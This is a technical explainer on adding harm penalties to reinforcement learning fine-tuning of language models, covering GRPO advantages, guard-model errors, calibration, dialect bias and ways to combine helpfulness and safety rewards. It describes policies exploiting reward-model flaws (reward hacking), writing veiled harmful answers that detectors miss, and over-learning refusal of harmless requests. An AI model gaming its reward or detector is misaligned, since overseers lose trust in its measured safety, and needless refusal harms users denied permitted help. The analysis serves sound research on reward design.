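# Penalising harmful output in reinforcement learning fine-tuning: reward design, detector evasion and the cost to correctness

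## What a harm penalty adds to reward-based fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning adjusts a language model that already writes fluent text so that it produces more of the answers its developers want. The model answers a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number (the reward), and the training software changes the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. A harm penalty subtracts from the reward when a separate classifier flags an answer as toxic or dangerous. Developers add it because a reward for correctness doesn't measure anything else about an answer, so accurate instructions for making a weapon would score well.

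### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy because it is a rule that gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability, π(y|x). A round of training starts with a batch of prompts from a dataset. The policy generates one or several answers to each, the scorer rates them, an update shifts the probabilities, and the next round begins with the slightly changed policy. This is much simpler than classical reinforcement learning, where an agent takes many steps through a changing world. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the whole answer usually counts as a single action, the reward comes once, at the end, and the answer does not affect the next prompt.

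The task reward, the part of the reward for being correct or helpful, can come from a learned model or from direct checks. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers to the same prompt, and it learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. In mathematics and programming, answers can be checked directly. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek-AI compared final answers with known solutions and ran generated code against test cases. It kept learned reward models out of this part of the training because it had seen models in training exploit their flaws, which researchers call reward hacking. For the same reason, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of a later 1,700-step stage. The same risk applies to penalising harm, because most detectors of harmful text are also learned models.

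Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of the two algorithms used for most reward-based fine-tuning. It makes answers that scored better than expected more likely, and clips each update so that no single batch changes the policy much. PPO also trains a second network, the value model, to estimate the expected score. This network is typically about as large as the policy.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. It samples n answers to the same prompt and takes their average reward as the expectation. The advantage of answer i is then

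Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. In the usual version, which scores only finished answers, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, whatever that token contributed.

Most recipes also penalise the policy for drifting from a fixed reference model π₀, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without such a penalty, a policy maximising a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* set it at 0.001. *AgentMath* (2025) dropped the KL penalty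 to help exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also left it out.

*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* drops the KL penalty, but its reward comes from a rule-based checker, so it is weak evidence for dropping the penalty when the reward includes a learned detector. Keeping the penalty does not correct a faulty reward, either. A mathematical analysis in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) finds that a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but does not determine the direction of the change. A policy that stays close to a well-behaved reference will mostly behave well, but the penalty itself carries no information about which answers are correct or harmful.

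### Harmful output and detector errors

Toxic output uses abusive language, such as insults, slurs or threats. Harmful output is a wider category, and it can be polite. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives a workable definition in its instructions for a judge model, which has to check whether an answer is offensive or discriminatory, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives consequential advice without modesty or care. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) set a stricter test in *Safe RLHF*, where human annotators could label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, but a flat refusal passes both tests.

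The detector that applies such a definition can miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones. Its catch rate is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Suppose a policy writes 10,000 answers, 200 of them harmful, and the detector has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 180 harmful answers and misses 20. It also flags 490 harmless ones, so nearly three quarters of the penalties fall on harmless answers. Both rates also change during training, because they depend on the answers the policy writes, and training changes those answers.

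### The basic objective and a single update

Putting the pieces together, the policy should maximise

E[ R(x, y) − λ·D(x, y) ] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and sampled answers, R is the task reward, D is the detector's verdict (1 for a flagged answer, 0 otherwise) and λ is the penalty weight. On average, then, a harmful answer loses λ times the catch rate and a harmless one loses λ times the false-alarm rate. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) is a recent instance of the design. It combines an ordinary reward model with a harm score that grows with every token continuing a malicious text, and trains on the result with GRPO. Subtraction is only one way of joining the two signals, but it is the easiest to follow through an update.

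For example, an irritated user might swear at the model and ask why a loop never ends. The policy samples four answers. Three name the bug and earn a task reward of 1, and the fourth declines to help and earns 0. One of the correct answers contains an open insult, which the detector flags. Another is just as contemptuous, but in veiled terms that the detector misses. The table uses λ = 2.

| Answer | Task reward | Flagged | Advantage without penalty | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
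|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and civil | 1 | no | +0.58 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Correct, open insult | 1 | yes | +0.58 | −1 | −1.51 |
| Declines to help | 0 | no | −1.73 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Correct, veiled contempt | 1 | no | +0.58 | 1 | +0.90 |

The update raises the log-probability of each answer's tokens in proportion to the answer's advantage, or lowers it if the advantage is negative. The open insult becomes much less likely, as the developer intended, but so do the sentences around it that correctly diagnosed the loop, because they share its advantage. The refusal had received the largest update in the group, but its advantage is now close to zero. The veiled contempt gains exactly as much as the civil answer because both receive the same reward. The KL term has no effect at this first step, when the policy and reference are still the same model, but it starts pulling the policy back towards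 the reference as they diverge.

A less fortunate sample shows how a penalty can teach refusal. If the two unflagged correct answers are replaced with flagged ones, the group holds three correct but insulting answers and a refusal. The rewards become −1, −1, −1 and 0, which gives the refusal an advantage of +1.73. It gets this advantage because it has the highest reward in the group, not because the reward favours refusing as such.

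If the detector flags all four answers, the penalty has no effect, because subtracting the same λ from every reward also lowers the mean by λ and leaves the advantages unchanged. When the task rewards differ, the update reinforces the most useful of the harmful answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained models on harmful prompts with a yes/no safety reward and found that all eight answers were unsafe in half of their groups. If p is the chance that a sampled answer is safe, a group of n contains both safe and unsafe answers with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.05 and n = 8 that is about 34%, so the policy gets no signal about safety from roughly two groups in three.

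### Why the penalty is not reward shaping in the strict sense

Engineers often add extra rewards to help a learner, a practice called reward shaping. This can encourage unintended behaviour. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The rider went in circles, collecting the bonus on each lap.

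Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are free of this danger. Give every state s of the task a number Φ(s), its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor by which the task discounts later rewards. Over a complete route the potentials of the states in between cancel, and if the final state has potential zero, all that remains is −Φ of the starting state. Every route from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best one stays the best. With a potential in place, the cyclist pays back on the way out whatever it earned on the way in. The condition is also necessary, as *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows: apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, any other change may make a worse policy optimal unless one knows more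 about the task. Later work, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), mapped the full set of harmless changes for particular tasks.

In language model training, each episode is a single step from prompt to finished answer, so the permitted bonus reduces to −Φ(x), which can depend on the prompt but not on the answer. GRPO would remove such a bonus anyway when it subtracts the group mean. A harm penalty falls outside the theorem because it varies between answers to the same prompt, as it must to change which answer scores highest. If a flagged answer earns a task reward of 1.0 and a harmless one earns 0.6, the developer wants the harmless answer to receive the higher total reward, which any λ above 0.4 ensures.

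The KL term softens this without changing it. The policy that maximises the basic objective has a closed form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp[(R(x, y) − λD(x, y)) / β]

Any term that depends only on the prompt cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The penalty does not cancel, and at the optimum it multiplies the odds of a flagged answer against an unflagged one by e^(−λ/β). With λ = 1 and β = 0.04, that factor is about one in 70 billion. Real training stops long before this optimum, but it moves in that direction. It lowers the odds of harmless answers that the detector flags by mistake in the same way, and no invariance theorem prevents this.

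Much of the current literature uses "reward shaping" more loosely. Dai and colleagues apply the term to a fixed weighting of helpfulness against harm. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for clipping and rescaling rewards. Neither usage implies that the policy that was best under the original reward remains best.

### Early experience with helpfulness and harmlessness

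An early study showed the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and picked the more harmful of two. A reward model trained on either set alone did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of both worked, and the exact proportions mattered less for larger models.

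Reinforcement learning on such a combined score still produced poor policies at first. Many gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who had expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Their explanation is convincing, because "I can't answer that" scores well on nearly every hostile prompt and is easy to learn. Their data made the problem worse. Workers had marked the more harmful answer but never the best possible one, so the model learned what to avoid but not what a good reply would look like. A larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

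### Three outcomes

A harm penalty is meant to make a policy's answers harmless while keeping them useful, but it can also make the policy less helpful. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), GRPO with a safety judge's probability as the reward cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded to 4% and 15% in two runs on a Llama model. However, every saved version of the policy did worse than the original model on general helpfulness. Adding a reward for helpfulness on ordinary prompts made the Llama policies more helpful than the original, but it was not enough to do the same for a Qwen model.

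The second outcome is that the model refuses more often. When Chen and colleagues applied plain GRPO to an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 52% to 19%. But refusals of harmless questions rose from 0.4% to 25.6%, and average accuracy on mathematics and science problems dropped by more than four points.

The third outcome is undetected harm, where the policy still produces harmful output but in a form that the detector does not flag, such as the veiled contempt in the worked example. All three outcomes lower the share of flagged answers, which is the number a developer watches during training. To tell them apart, the developer needs a measure of usefulness and a second judge, human or machine, that was not used to compute the reward.

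## Choosing a detector and defining what it flags

A detector applies someone's definition of harm, so choosing a detector starts with that definition. Developers call the document that sets out the definition a safety policy. This is unrelated to the reinforcement learning term "policy", which means the model being trained.

### The rules come first

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen Team, has fairly typical rules. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists eight categories of harmful answer, including violence, self-harm, leaked personal data and copyright violation. Another of the eight, "unethical acts", ranges from insults to extremism. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes another Alibaba team's guard model, which uses 28 categories. One of them is medical diagnosis or treatment advice without professional qualifications. A developer who subtracts reward for every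 answer flagged under that category may well train a medical assistant to stop giving medical advice.

Small differences in a rule's wording can change whether a detector flags an output. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed attempt at an operation can break a rule against attempting it without breaking a rule against completing it. Benchmark labels also depend on the rules used. *CourtGuard* (2026) lists benchmark answers labelled "safe" that break other published rules. One recommends cinnamon and raw egg to regulate blood sugar, which breaks a rule from the industry body MLCommons against presenting false information as fact.

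Rules can also define levels of severity. Qwen3Guard has three labels: "unsafe" for content that is harmful in most settings, "safe", and "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on context or application. A developer can then apply the full penalty weight to unsafe answers and a smaller weight, or none, to controversial ones.

For a reward, the rules must also specify that the detector judges the answer rather than the prompt, because a verdict on the prompt alone is the same for every answer in a GRPO group and so cancels out. The detector usually still needs to see the prompt, since an answer like "yes, two spoonfuls" can't be judged without the question, but the prompt can distort the verdict. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompt swayed the verdict on the answer in about 30% of cases for WildGuard, a widely used guard model, and in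 6% for the paper's own LLaDA-Guard. In training, this error could penalise a good answer because the question was harmful.

### Kinds of detector

| Kind | Learns from | Returns | Cost per answer | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity scorer | Online comments with human ratings | Score from 0 to 1 | Very low | Flags swearing, dialect and identity terms; misses polite harm |
| Guard model | Prompts and answers with safe/unsafe labels | Label, often a category and a probability | One pass through a small or mid-sized model | Reacts to alarming phrases; ignores rules it did not learn |
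| Cost model | Pairs of answers, with the more harmful one marked | Number without fixed limits | One pass | Orders answers without showing where harm begins |
| Grader with a rubric | General training, plus rules it reads each time | Verdict, often with reasons | High if it reasons in writing | Misapplies rules that differ from the usual ones |
| Activation probe | Internal activations of a language model, with labels | Probability, often at every token | Very low if that model is already running | May drift when the model's weights change |

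Most published comparisons report the F1 score, which combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

F1 depends heavily on how much of the test set is harmful. The detector from the earlier example has an F1 of 92 out of 100 on a test set that is half harmful, but 41 on the 10,000 answers of which 200 were harmful. A detector with a high published F1 may therefore score lower in training, where harmful answers can be much rarer.

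**Toxicity scorers.** Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, was the standard for years. It is no longer an option for new work. The closure notice on Jigsaw's *Perspective API* site gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, and Jigsaw stopped accepting usage requests after February. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and describe faults that would be serious in a reward. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so abuse at the end of a long answer would have gone unpenalised. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic.

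OpenAI's free moderation endpoint has the same versioning problem, because the model may change while the name customers use to call it stays the same. Its accuracy also varies between sets of prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports F1 scores of 37.8, 12.1 and 61.4 for it on three such sets.

Many guard models have downloadable weights, so a developer can freeze one version for a whole training run. Speed matters because a training step with 512 prompts and eight answers to each needs 4,096 verdicts. Small guards do well. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters that had the second-highest average F1 on answers in its comparison and up to 16.6 times lower latency than guards built on language models. Written reasoning does not reliably help with ordinary harm categories. In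 *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that outputs only a label averaged 77.3 on answers, against 76.6 and 77.1 for two versions of a guard that reasons first.

Guard models typically err by flagging harmless text that contains an alarming phrase. Lek and colleagues tested guards on harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard classified 77% of them as harmless, the largest Qwen3Guard 80% and Llama Guard 3, from Meta, 95%. But Llama Guard 3's leniency came with worse results on test sets that mixed harmful and harmless text.

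**Cost models.** Comparisons alone only put answers in order. The milder of two bomb recipes gets the lower cost, but no value marks the point where harm begins. Dai and colleagues solved this in *Safe RLHF* by adding safe/unsafe labels to the training loss:

loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

Here C₁ is the cost of the more harmful answer, C₂ is the cost of the other, σ is the logistic function, and s is +1 for an answer labelled "unsafe" and −1 for a safe one. The first term pushes C₁ above C₂. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so the sign of the cost indicates whether an answer is unsafe and its size indicates how severe the harm is.

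**Graders with a rubric** read the developer's own rules along with each answer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the company's downloadable grader when harms are new or changing, when the subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, or when a developer has too few examples to train one. OpenAI published ready-made rules for this grader in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

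Guards with fixed rules cannot replace a grader when the rules are unusual. When Feng and colleagues tested such guards on DynaBench, a benchmark of custom rules, the two larger versions of Qwen3Guard caught only about 2% of violations. DynaGuard-8B, which takes the rules as input, caught 69%. Reasoning also helps. In tests for *YuFeng-XGuard* with new rules for an online shop, the general model Qwen3-8B scored an F1 of 0.49 when it answered at once and 0.92 when it reasoned first.

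Graders still make mistakes when given unusual rules. In the same tests, gpt-oss-safeguard applied the new shop rules with a precision of 0.99 but caught only 64% of violations. When the testers widened or narrowed familiar categories, it caught 95%, but precision fell to 0.52, so almost half of its flags were wrong. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* found that gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard missed up to 75% of unsafe content, while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard caught 84%. Yet with the YuFeng team's detailed annotation rules, gpt-oss-safeguard came within two points of Qwen3Guard on answers, so its performance probably depends a lot on the rules it is given.

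**Activation probes** detect harmful output from a language model's internal activations, which already contain much of the information that a separate guard would have to recompute. *PGuard* (2026) adds a small classifier that uses activations from several layers of a frozen model to estimate the probability of harm at each token. It slowed a 122-billion-parameter model by only 0.8% to 2.3%. Its best version had an average score of 0.860 on answers, close to Qwen3Guard's 0.866, and it flagged 2.3% to 2.8% of answers in ordinary harmless traffic.

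Those figures hold for a model whose weights stay fixed. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so the activations gradually stop resembling those the probe was trained on. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model avoids this drift, but the copy then has to process every answer, which removes much of the saving in compute.

### What Qwen3Guard's scores show about disagreement

The Qwen Team trained stricter and more permissive models on one half of its data, applied them to the other half, and labelled items "controversial" where the models disagreed. Qwen3Guard counts controversial content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

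The report's headline averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. A reward has to use the same mode throughout, so the table below shows a separate average for each mode, calculated from the published F1 scores of the 8-billion-parameter version.

| Test material | Strict | Loose | Best other guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts (7 sets) | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 (PolyGuard) |
| English answers (7 sets) | 83.6 | 82.4 | 79.9 (WildGuard) |
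| Chinese prompts (3 sets) | 81.5 | 78.6 | 68.4 (PolyGuard) |
| Chinese answers (4 sets) | 85.9 | 85.3 | 63.0 (NemoGuard) |

Qwen3Guard's headline score for English prompts is 90.0, but with a fixed mode it falls slightly behind PolyGuard, another guard model. It stays ahead in both modes on answers, which matter more for a reward. Much of its large lead in Chinese comes from a test set on politically sensitive topics that the Qwen Team made and on which other guards score very low. Without that set, the lead on Chinese answers shrinks from 23 points to 8. Qwen3Guard's scores on answers in other languages are consistent, between 76 and 79 in every language that the report lists separately.

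A detector's score depends heavily on its rules for borderline content, which are the only difference between the two modes. On prompts from the Aegis benchmark, which has strict labels, the same model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. WildGuard also fits Aegis well but is too restrictive for OpenAI's set.

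The Qwen Team found more disagreement about prompts than about answers. The team suggests that some benchmarks allow a doubtful prompt on the assumption that the model will answer it safely, while others block the prompt itself. This is mildly encouraging for reward design, since rewards are based on answers. Still, two guards may label an answer differently because their rules differ on a borderline case, not because either guard made an error.

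The same effect makes it hard to name the best guard of 2026. *PGuard* compares several on eight sets of answers. YuFeng-XGuard has the highest average at 0.881, followed by Qwen3Guard at 0.866, with WildGuard behind them at 0.816. But one of the eight sets is S-Eval, and YuFeng-XGuard's categories come from S-Eval's list. Without S-Eval, their averages are 0.876, 0.877 and 0.871 respectively, which is practically a tie. In tests by Lek and colleagues on different sets, LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard both scored about 85, two points above Qwen3Guard.

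Scores from different publications are even less comparable. Llama Guard 3 scores 45.2 on answers from the SafeRLHF dataset in the Qwen Team's report and 88.9 in *YuFeng-XGuard*. The two teams presumably prepared the test items differently. Averages also hide gaps in coverage. The five separate guard models in *PGuard* score between 0.04 and 0.21 on biology questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for weapons, although most of them do well on openly dangerous requests.

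### How detector bias becomes model behaviour

A detector can wrongly flag harmless answers more often in some kinds of language than in others, which gives those answers a larger average penalty. Suppose it flags 5% of harmless answers in standard English and 20% in African-American English. If each flag subtracts λ = 2 from the reward, the average penalty is 0.1 for harmless answers in standard English and 0.4 for those in African-American English. Training then makes the model less likely to use the dialect, even if no developer intended that. The same happens to topics if words associated with them, such as "gay", raise the detector's score.

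Researchers documented this effect before harm penalties in reinforcement learning became common. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four ways of making the language model GPT-2 less toxic, including further training on non-toxic text and steering its output with a toxicity classifier. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

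The effect depended heavily on the strength of the intervention. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. Under the strongest setting of another method, the ratio was almost 400. Human judges also found that the detoxified models tended to change the subject when a prompt was in African-American English. Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the training labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minority groups, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and mentions of these groups with toxicity.

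*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found similar damage with a larger model. Filtering both training data and output cut the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts from 44% to 1% on harmless prompts. After strong detoxification, however, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained, so further optimisation against the scorer would have removed much text that people did not find toxic.

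Neither study used reinforcement learning, but both attribute the bias to the labels, and a reward that uses the same labels should reproduce it. Hartmann and colleagues later found that Perspective API still flagged African-American English, LGBTQ+ content and reclaimed slurs too often, while it missed hate against marginalised groups. Developers also used Perspective API both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models, so the grades could not reveal what the filter had wrongly removed. Likewise, if a reward and an evaluation use the same detector, the evaluation cannot reveal the errors that the detector introduced during training.

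Bias can also make a penalty too weak. On a set of toxic prompts in many languages, the Qwen Team measured WildGuard's F1 at 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. If WildGuard is similarly uneven when it classifies answers, the penalty would rarely apply in Arabic. An average score hides these differences, so a developer has to measure errors separately for each dialect, language and topic the model will handle.

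### A probability or a yes/no verdict

Many detectors can return a probability, which carries more information than the verdict a developer gets by applying a threshold to it. When a detector flags every answer in a group, a penalty based on verdicts has no effect, but one based on probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 would still favour the mildest answer.

The extra detail in probabilities can do harm when all the answers are fine. Suppose the detector gives four equally correct, harmless answers probabilities of harm of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the last answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, whatever the penalty weight. A meaningless difference of one percentage point therefore affects training as strongly as a real difference would. With verdicts, all four advantages would be zero.

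A probability is also useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are harmful. Welbl and colleagues treated Perspective's scores as calibrated, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised them on a half-toxic dataset. If a score of 0.7 is right for such a dataset but only 2% of a model's answers are toxic, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 4.5% that an answer scored 0.7 is toxic.

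Guard models also have calibration problems. Lek and colleagues measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy at 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking texts by harmfulness but only middling at classifying them at the standard threshold of 0.5. The threshold was in the wrong place, which a developer can correct by moving it.

Detectors that reason before answering produce especially extreme probabilities. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, explain that the written reasoning usually already contains the conclusion, so the final label gets a probability near 0 or 1. Averaging over several sampled chains of reasoning gives smoother values but takes several times as much compute.

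*Jev-as-a-Reward* trained on a judge's probability and reduced harmful answers, which shows that the approach can work but not that it is better than a yes-or-no verdict. A sensible compromise is to apply no penalty below a threshold τ and increase it steadily above, for example with D = max(0, p − τ)/(1 − τ), where p is the judge's probability. Answers below τ then differ only in task reward, while those above it are still penalised according to their probability. If the probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, a yes-or-no verdict is simpler and loses little information.

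### A short selection procedure

1. Write the rules, with examples on both sides of each boundary, and compare them with the categories of every candidate detector. Switch off categories that the application needs to allow. If the rules are unusual, put a grader on the shortlist.

2. Have people label answers from the model that is about to be trained. Liu and colleagues describe how specialists at Meta first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Include harmless answers to hostile prompts, and the dialects, languages and technical subjects that users will bring.

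3. Give every candidate the same false-alarm rate by adjusting its threshold, then compare catch rates. *ExpGuard* (2026) does this at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. At 1%, 300 harmless answers contain only about three false alarms, so this step needs a thousand or more. They are cheap to collect, because most answers are harmless.

4. Repeat the comparison for each dialect, language and topic. Reject a detector that flags one group's harmless answers far more often, even if its overall score is the best.

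5. Check whether the probabilities are calibrated on these answers, and choose between a verdict and a thresholded probability accordingly.

6. Time the detector on a full training batch and freeze its version, along with the exact wording of any rubric. Keep a good runner-up, preferably with different training data, as the held-out detector.

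## Combining correctness and harm in one reward

Once a harm detector is added, every sampled answer has two scores, one for usefulness and one for harm. PPO and GRPO use a single reward, so the developer has to choose a formula that combines the two scores. Formulas that look similar can reinforce very different answers.

### Four formulas and one example

Let h be an answer's helpfulness and s its safety, both from 0 to 1, where s = 1 means fully safe. The quantity 1 − s then takes the place of the detector's verdict D in the basic objective. There are four main ways to combine the scores:

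- weighted sum: r = h − λ(1 − s)
- product: r = h·s
- floor for violations: r = h if s ≥ τ, otherwise a fixed low value f
- switch: r = s if the prompt is sensitive or s < τ, otherwise r = h

Suppose a user asks how thieves get into locked cars. One answer gives complete working instructions. A borderline answer names the tools but omits some steps. A partial answer describes the common methods in general terms and explains how owners can protect themselves. A fourth answer is a bare refusal. The table uses τ = 0.8 and f = 0 for the floor, and τ = 0.15 for the switch.

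| Answer | h | s | Sum, λ = 0.2 | Sum, λ = 1 | Product | Floor | Switch, ordinary prompt | Switch, sensitive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, harmful | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Partial, safe | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

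With λ = 0.2, the sum ranks the borderline answer first, the full instructions second and the safe answer below both. The safe answer scores above the full instructions once λ exceeds 0.3, and above the borderline answer once λ exceeds 0.5. Once λ exceeds 0.9, the bare refusal also scores above the full instructions. The product ranks the safe answer first and has no weight to set.

The floor does too, but only because τ is 0.8. With τ = 0.5, the borderline answer would pass and earn its full 0.9. The switch has the same weakness on ordinary prompts. On sensitive prompts, its weakness is instead that the bare refusal earns as much as the useful safe answer.

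GRPO reinforces every answer that scores above its group's average, not only the highest-ranked one. Under the product reward, the safe answer has an advantage of +1.25 and the borderline answer has one of +0.70, so both are reinforced. Training discourages the borderline answer only once better answers are common enough to raise the group's average above the borderline answer's score of 0.54.

The depth of a floor matters for the same reason. Lowering f from 0 to −1 raises the refusal's advantage from −0.34 to +0.55, because the two flagged answers pull the average down. The lower floor therefore teaches the model to refuse.

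### Where the sum and the product differ

If the reward is the sum of a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, a given improvement in safety adds the same amount however helpful the answer is. If the reward is their product, that improvement adds an amount proportional to h, and a given improvement in helpfulness adds an amount proportional to s. Under the product, a fully unsafe answer (s = 0) therefore earns zero however helpful it is.

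When every answer in a group is fully unsafe, multiplying the two scores gives them all a reward of zero. The policy then doesn't learn to write better harmful instructions, as it would if the scores were added, but it doesn't learn to avoid them either.

The product also gives a refusal with a helpfulness score of 0 a reward of 0, the same as complete instructions for a crime. A developer who multiplies the scores therefore has to make sure that a refusal earns some helpfulness. The developer can still adjust the strength of the safety term, for instance by using h·s², which would lower the borderline answer's reward from 0.54 to 0.32 and leave the safe answers unchanged.

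There is a probabilistic argument for multiplying. If h is the probability that people would find an answer helpful enough, s is the probability that they would find it harmless enough, and the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and answer, then h·s is the probability that it is both. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use the logarithm of this product as the reward:

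u = log σ(Rₕ − Rₕ⁰) + log σ(Rₛ − Rₛ⁰)

Here Rₕ and Rₛ are the raw scores from two reward models, and Rₕ⁰ and Rₛ⁰ are the scores of reference answers that are just good enough. For harmlessness, the reference score was that of a stock refusal. For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the score that the best 15% of the original model's answers exceed.

An example from the same paper shows why adding raw scores can fail. One answer beats each of the two references with probability 0.9, while another beats one reference with probability 0.45 and the other with probability 0.99. Their raw scores have the same sum, because the second answer's extreme score on one property makes up for its poor score on the other. The transformed reward favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8.

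Wang and colleagues then trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with several strengths of KL penalty. In evaluations by a separate judge model, the transformed reward gave better results at every strength, while models trained on the raw sum usually lost on one of the two properties. The logarithm ranks answers exactly as the product does but penalises low scores much more heavily, because it falls without limit as s approaches zero, while the product falls only to zero.

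### Safe-completions: the product in use

OpenAI used the product reward to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier OpenAI models had learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 supplied full calculations when a user asked in neutral technical language how to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording of the same request.

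Safe-completion training assesses the safety of the answer rather than the prompt. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives reasons and suggests alternatives. A base reasoning model, given OpenAI's content policy, writes these examples, and a judge model removes unsafe ones. The final training prompts omit the policy text, so the model has to learn to recall it.

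In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score the final answer given the prompt. The safety model gives 1 to an answer that complies with the policy, 0 to a severe or definite violation, and an intermediate score to a borderline case. The helpfulness model gives a high score to an answer that does what the user asked (direct helpfulness) or serves the user's underlying goals and well-being (indirect helpfulness), for example with safe alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal. The reward is the product of the helpfulness score h and the safety score s, r = h·s.

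Counting indirect helpfulness covers a case that the product alone handles badly. If a request has no safe direct answer, the model can still earn a good reward by refusing well. In the car example, a refusal that tells a locked-out owner how to find a locksmith would score above a bare "I can't help with that".

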